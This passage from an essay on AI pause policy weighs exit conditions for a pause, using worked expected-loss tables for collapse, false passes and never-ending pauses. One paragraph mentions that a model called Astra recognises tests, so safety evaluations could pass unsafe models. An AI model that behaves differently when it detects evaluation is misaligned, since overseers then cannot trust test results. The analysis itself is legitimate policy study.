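People also disagree about whether campaigning for a pause helps or hurts if no pause follows. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi summarises and disputes the argument of Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. He objects to telling safety-minded employees to leave AI companies regardless of what rivals do, because those companies would then have fewer such people if development continued. thezvi thinks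 public resignations clearly work as a warning.

The same reasoning applies to the staff of a company that pauses. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that the company move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resume training if its pause does not persuade others to stop. Resuming would be no safer than before, but the company would still have its staff, and nobody would have to break a promise. Irving also sees a problem with such conditions, because they would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do well.

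Governments can repair some failed pauses. After the nuclear testing moratorium collapsed in 1961, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban within two years. Parties to an AI pause could do something similar if they acted before anyone trained a system that they could not control. They would probably need inspectors to keep working through the dispute and AI development to resume slowly enough that they could halt it again.

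### A worked example

We can combine these considerations by calculating the expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a sound planned end causes a loss of 5, a false pass 25, a collapse 30 and a never-ending pause 20. The units are arbitrary, and both the losses and the probabilities are assumptions.

| Outcome | Loss | Chance without conditions | Contribution | Chance with conditions | Contribution |
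|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound planned end | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| False pass | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.75 |
| Collapse | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Never-ending pause | 20 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.10 | 2 |
| **Expected loss** | | | **20.5** | | **15.75** |

Conditions reduce the expected loss by 4.75, even though they introduce false passes. Most of the benefit comes from halving the chance of collapse, which alone reduces the loss by 7.5.

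That assumption is also the easiest to dispute. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a conditional pause requires states to restrain a technology they increasingly associate with survival and military advantage. If so, states might leave the pause however good its conditions were. Suppose conditions left the chance of collapse at 0.50, with 0.30 for a sound end, 0.10 for a false pass and 0.10 for a never-ending pause. The expected loss would be 21, slightly worse than with no conditions.

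To see how many false passes the plan could tolerate, keep the chances of collapse and of a never-ending pause at 0.25 and 0.10. The remaining 0.65 is then divided between sound ends and false passes. If f is the chance of a false pass, the expected loss is:

5 × (0.65 − f) + 25f + 7.5 + 2 = 12.75 + 20f

This reaches 20.5 when f is about 0.39, so conditions would lose their advantage only if about 60% of planned ends were mistakes. That margin seems generous, but it assumes that a false pass is slightly less harmful than a collapse. With the original chances, conditions would also lose their advantage if the loss from a false pass were more than about 57. Someone who expects a false pass to end in extinction and a collapse to be repairable might well set the loss that high.

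The advantage of having conditions also depends on how much harm a collapse causes. If the parties could repair half of all collapses, and a repaired one caused a loss of only 10, the average loss would fall from 30 to 20 and the advantage would shrink from 4.75 to 2.25. The advantage would disappear if the average loss fell to 11.

Bostrom's figures suggest that the loss from a never-ending pause should be higher than 20. On his simplest assumptions, a person who never gets superintelligence misses 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life, almost as many as someone it kills immediately. Raising the loss to 30 makes fixed conditions look even better, with an expected loss of 16.75, compared with 22.5 without them.

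Someone who thinks superintelligence should never exist would assign no loss to a never-ending pause and consider every planned end as bad as a false pass. The expected loss would then be 22.5 without conditions and 23.75 with them. People who disagree about exit conditions may therefore agree about how pauses fail but disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

The example is simplified in several ways. It treats all collapses alike, although one after ten years of safety research would probably be less dangerous than one after six months, unless a large stockpile of chips had built up. It treats the outcomes as separate, but a pause that seems endless may collapse later, and the parties may notice a false pass and stop again. It also leaves out the possibility that governments without formal conditions could agree to resume too early.

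The comparison also leaves out a world with no pause, so it cannot show that either kind of pause is worthwhile. Negotiators might argue over the conditions for so long that they never agree on a pause. An average also does not show how extreme the losses could be. A certain loss of 25 and a one-in-four chance of losing 100 have the same average, but few people would be indifferent between them if 100 meant extinction.

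### When conditions make things worse

Badly chosen conditions can easily do more harm than good. The table shows three ways this could happen. The middle column covers any restart that the parties permit while restarting is still unsafe, including one on a fixed date.

| Design | Sound end | Unsafe permitted restart | Collapse | Never-ending pause | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions too strict to meet | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 23.5 |
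| Tests too easy to game | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 21.75 |
| An end date that everyone prepares for | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 21.5 |

All three are worse than the open-ended pause, with its expected loss of 20.5.

Exit conditions that nobody can meet, perhaps including mathematical proof of safety, make a pause open-ended. Governments would probably realise this after a few years, and those that had joined because they were promised an exit would have good reason to leave. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing to review any condition on which researchers had made no measurable progress, although developers would then have an incentive to ask for easier terms.

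Tests that are too easy to game cause the opposite problem. The pause ends on time and with everyone's approval, but that approval is weak evidence that the models are safe. Astra's ability to recognise tests makes this a serious concern, because a developer might pass without intending to cheat. If officials could not tell how often their tests passed unsafe models, they would not know whether they were above or below the threshold of 0.39.

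A known end date makes collapse less likely because an impatient government can wait for it, but it also lets companies spend the whole pause preparing to restart. In the table, the loss from an unsafe restart therefore rises from 25 to 35, because several developers could start at once with stockpiled chips. Without that preparation, the expected loss would be 17.5, which is lower than for an open-ended pause. If preparation pushes the loss from an unsafe restart above 32.5, the open-ended pause has the lower expected loss.

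PauseAI accepts that a pause of fixed length could let less careful companies catch up and then resume unsafely. A later end date would not necessarily fix this, because it would give developers more time to stockpile as well as giving safety researchers more time to work.
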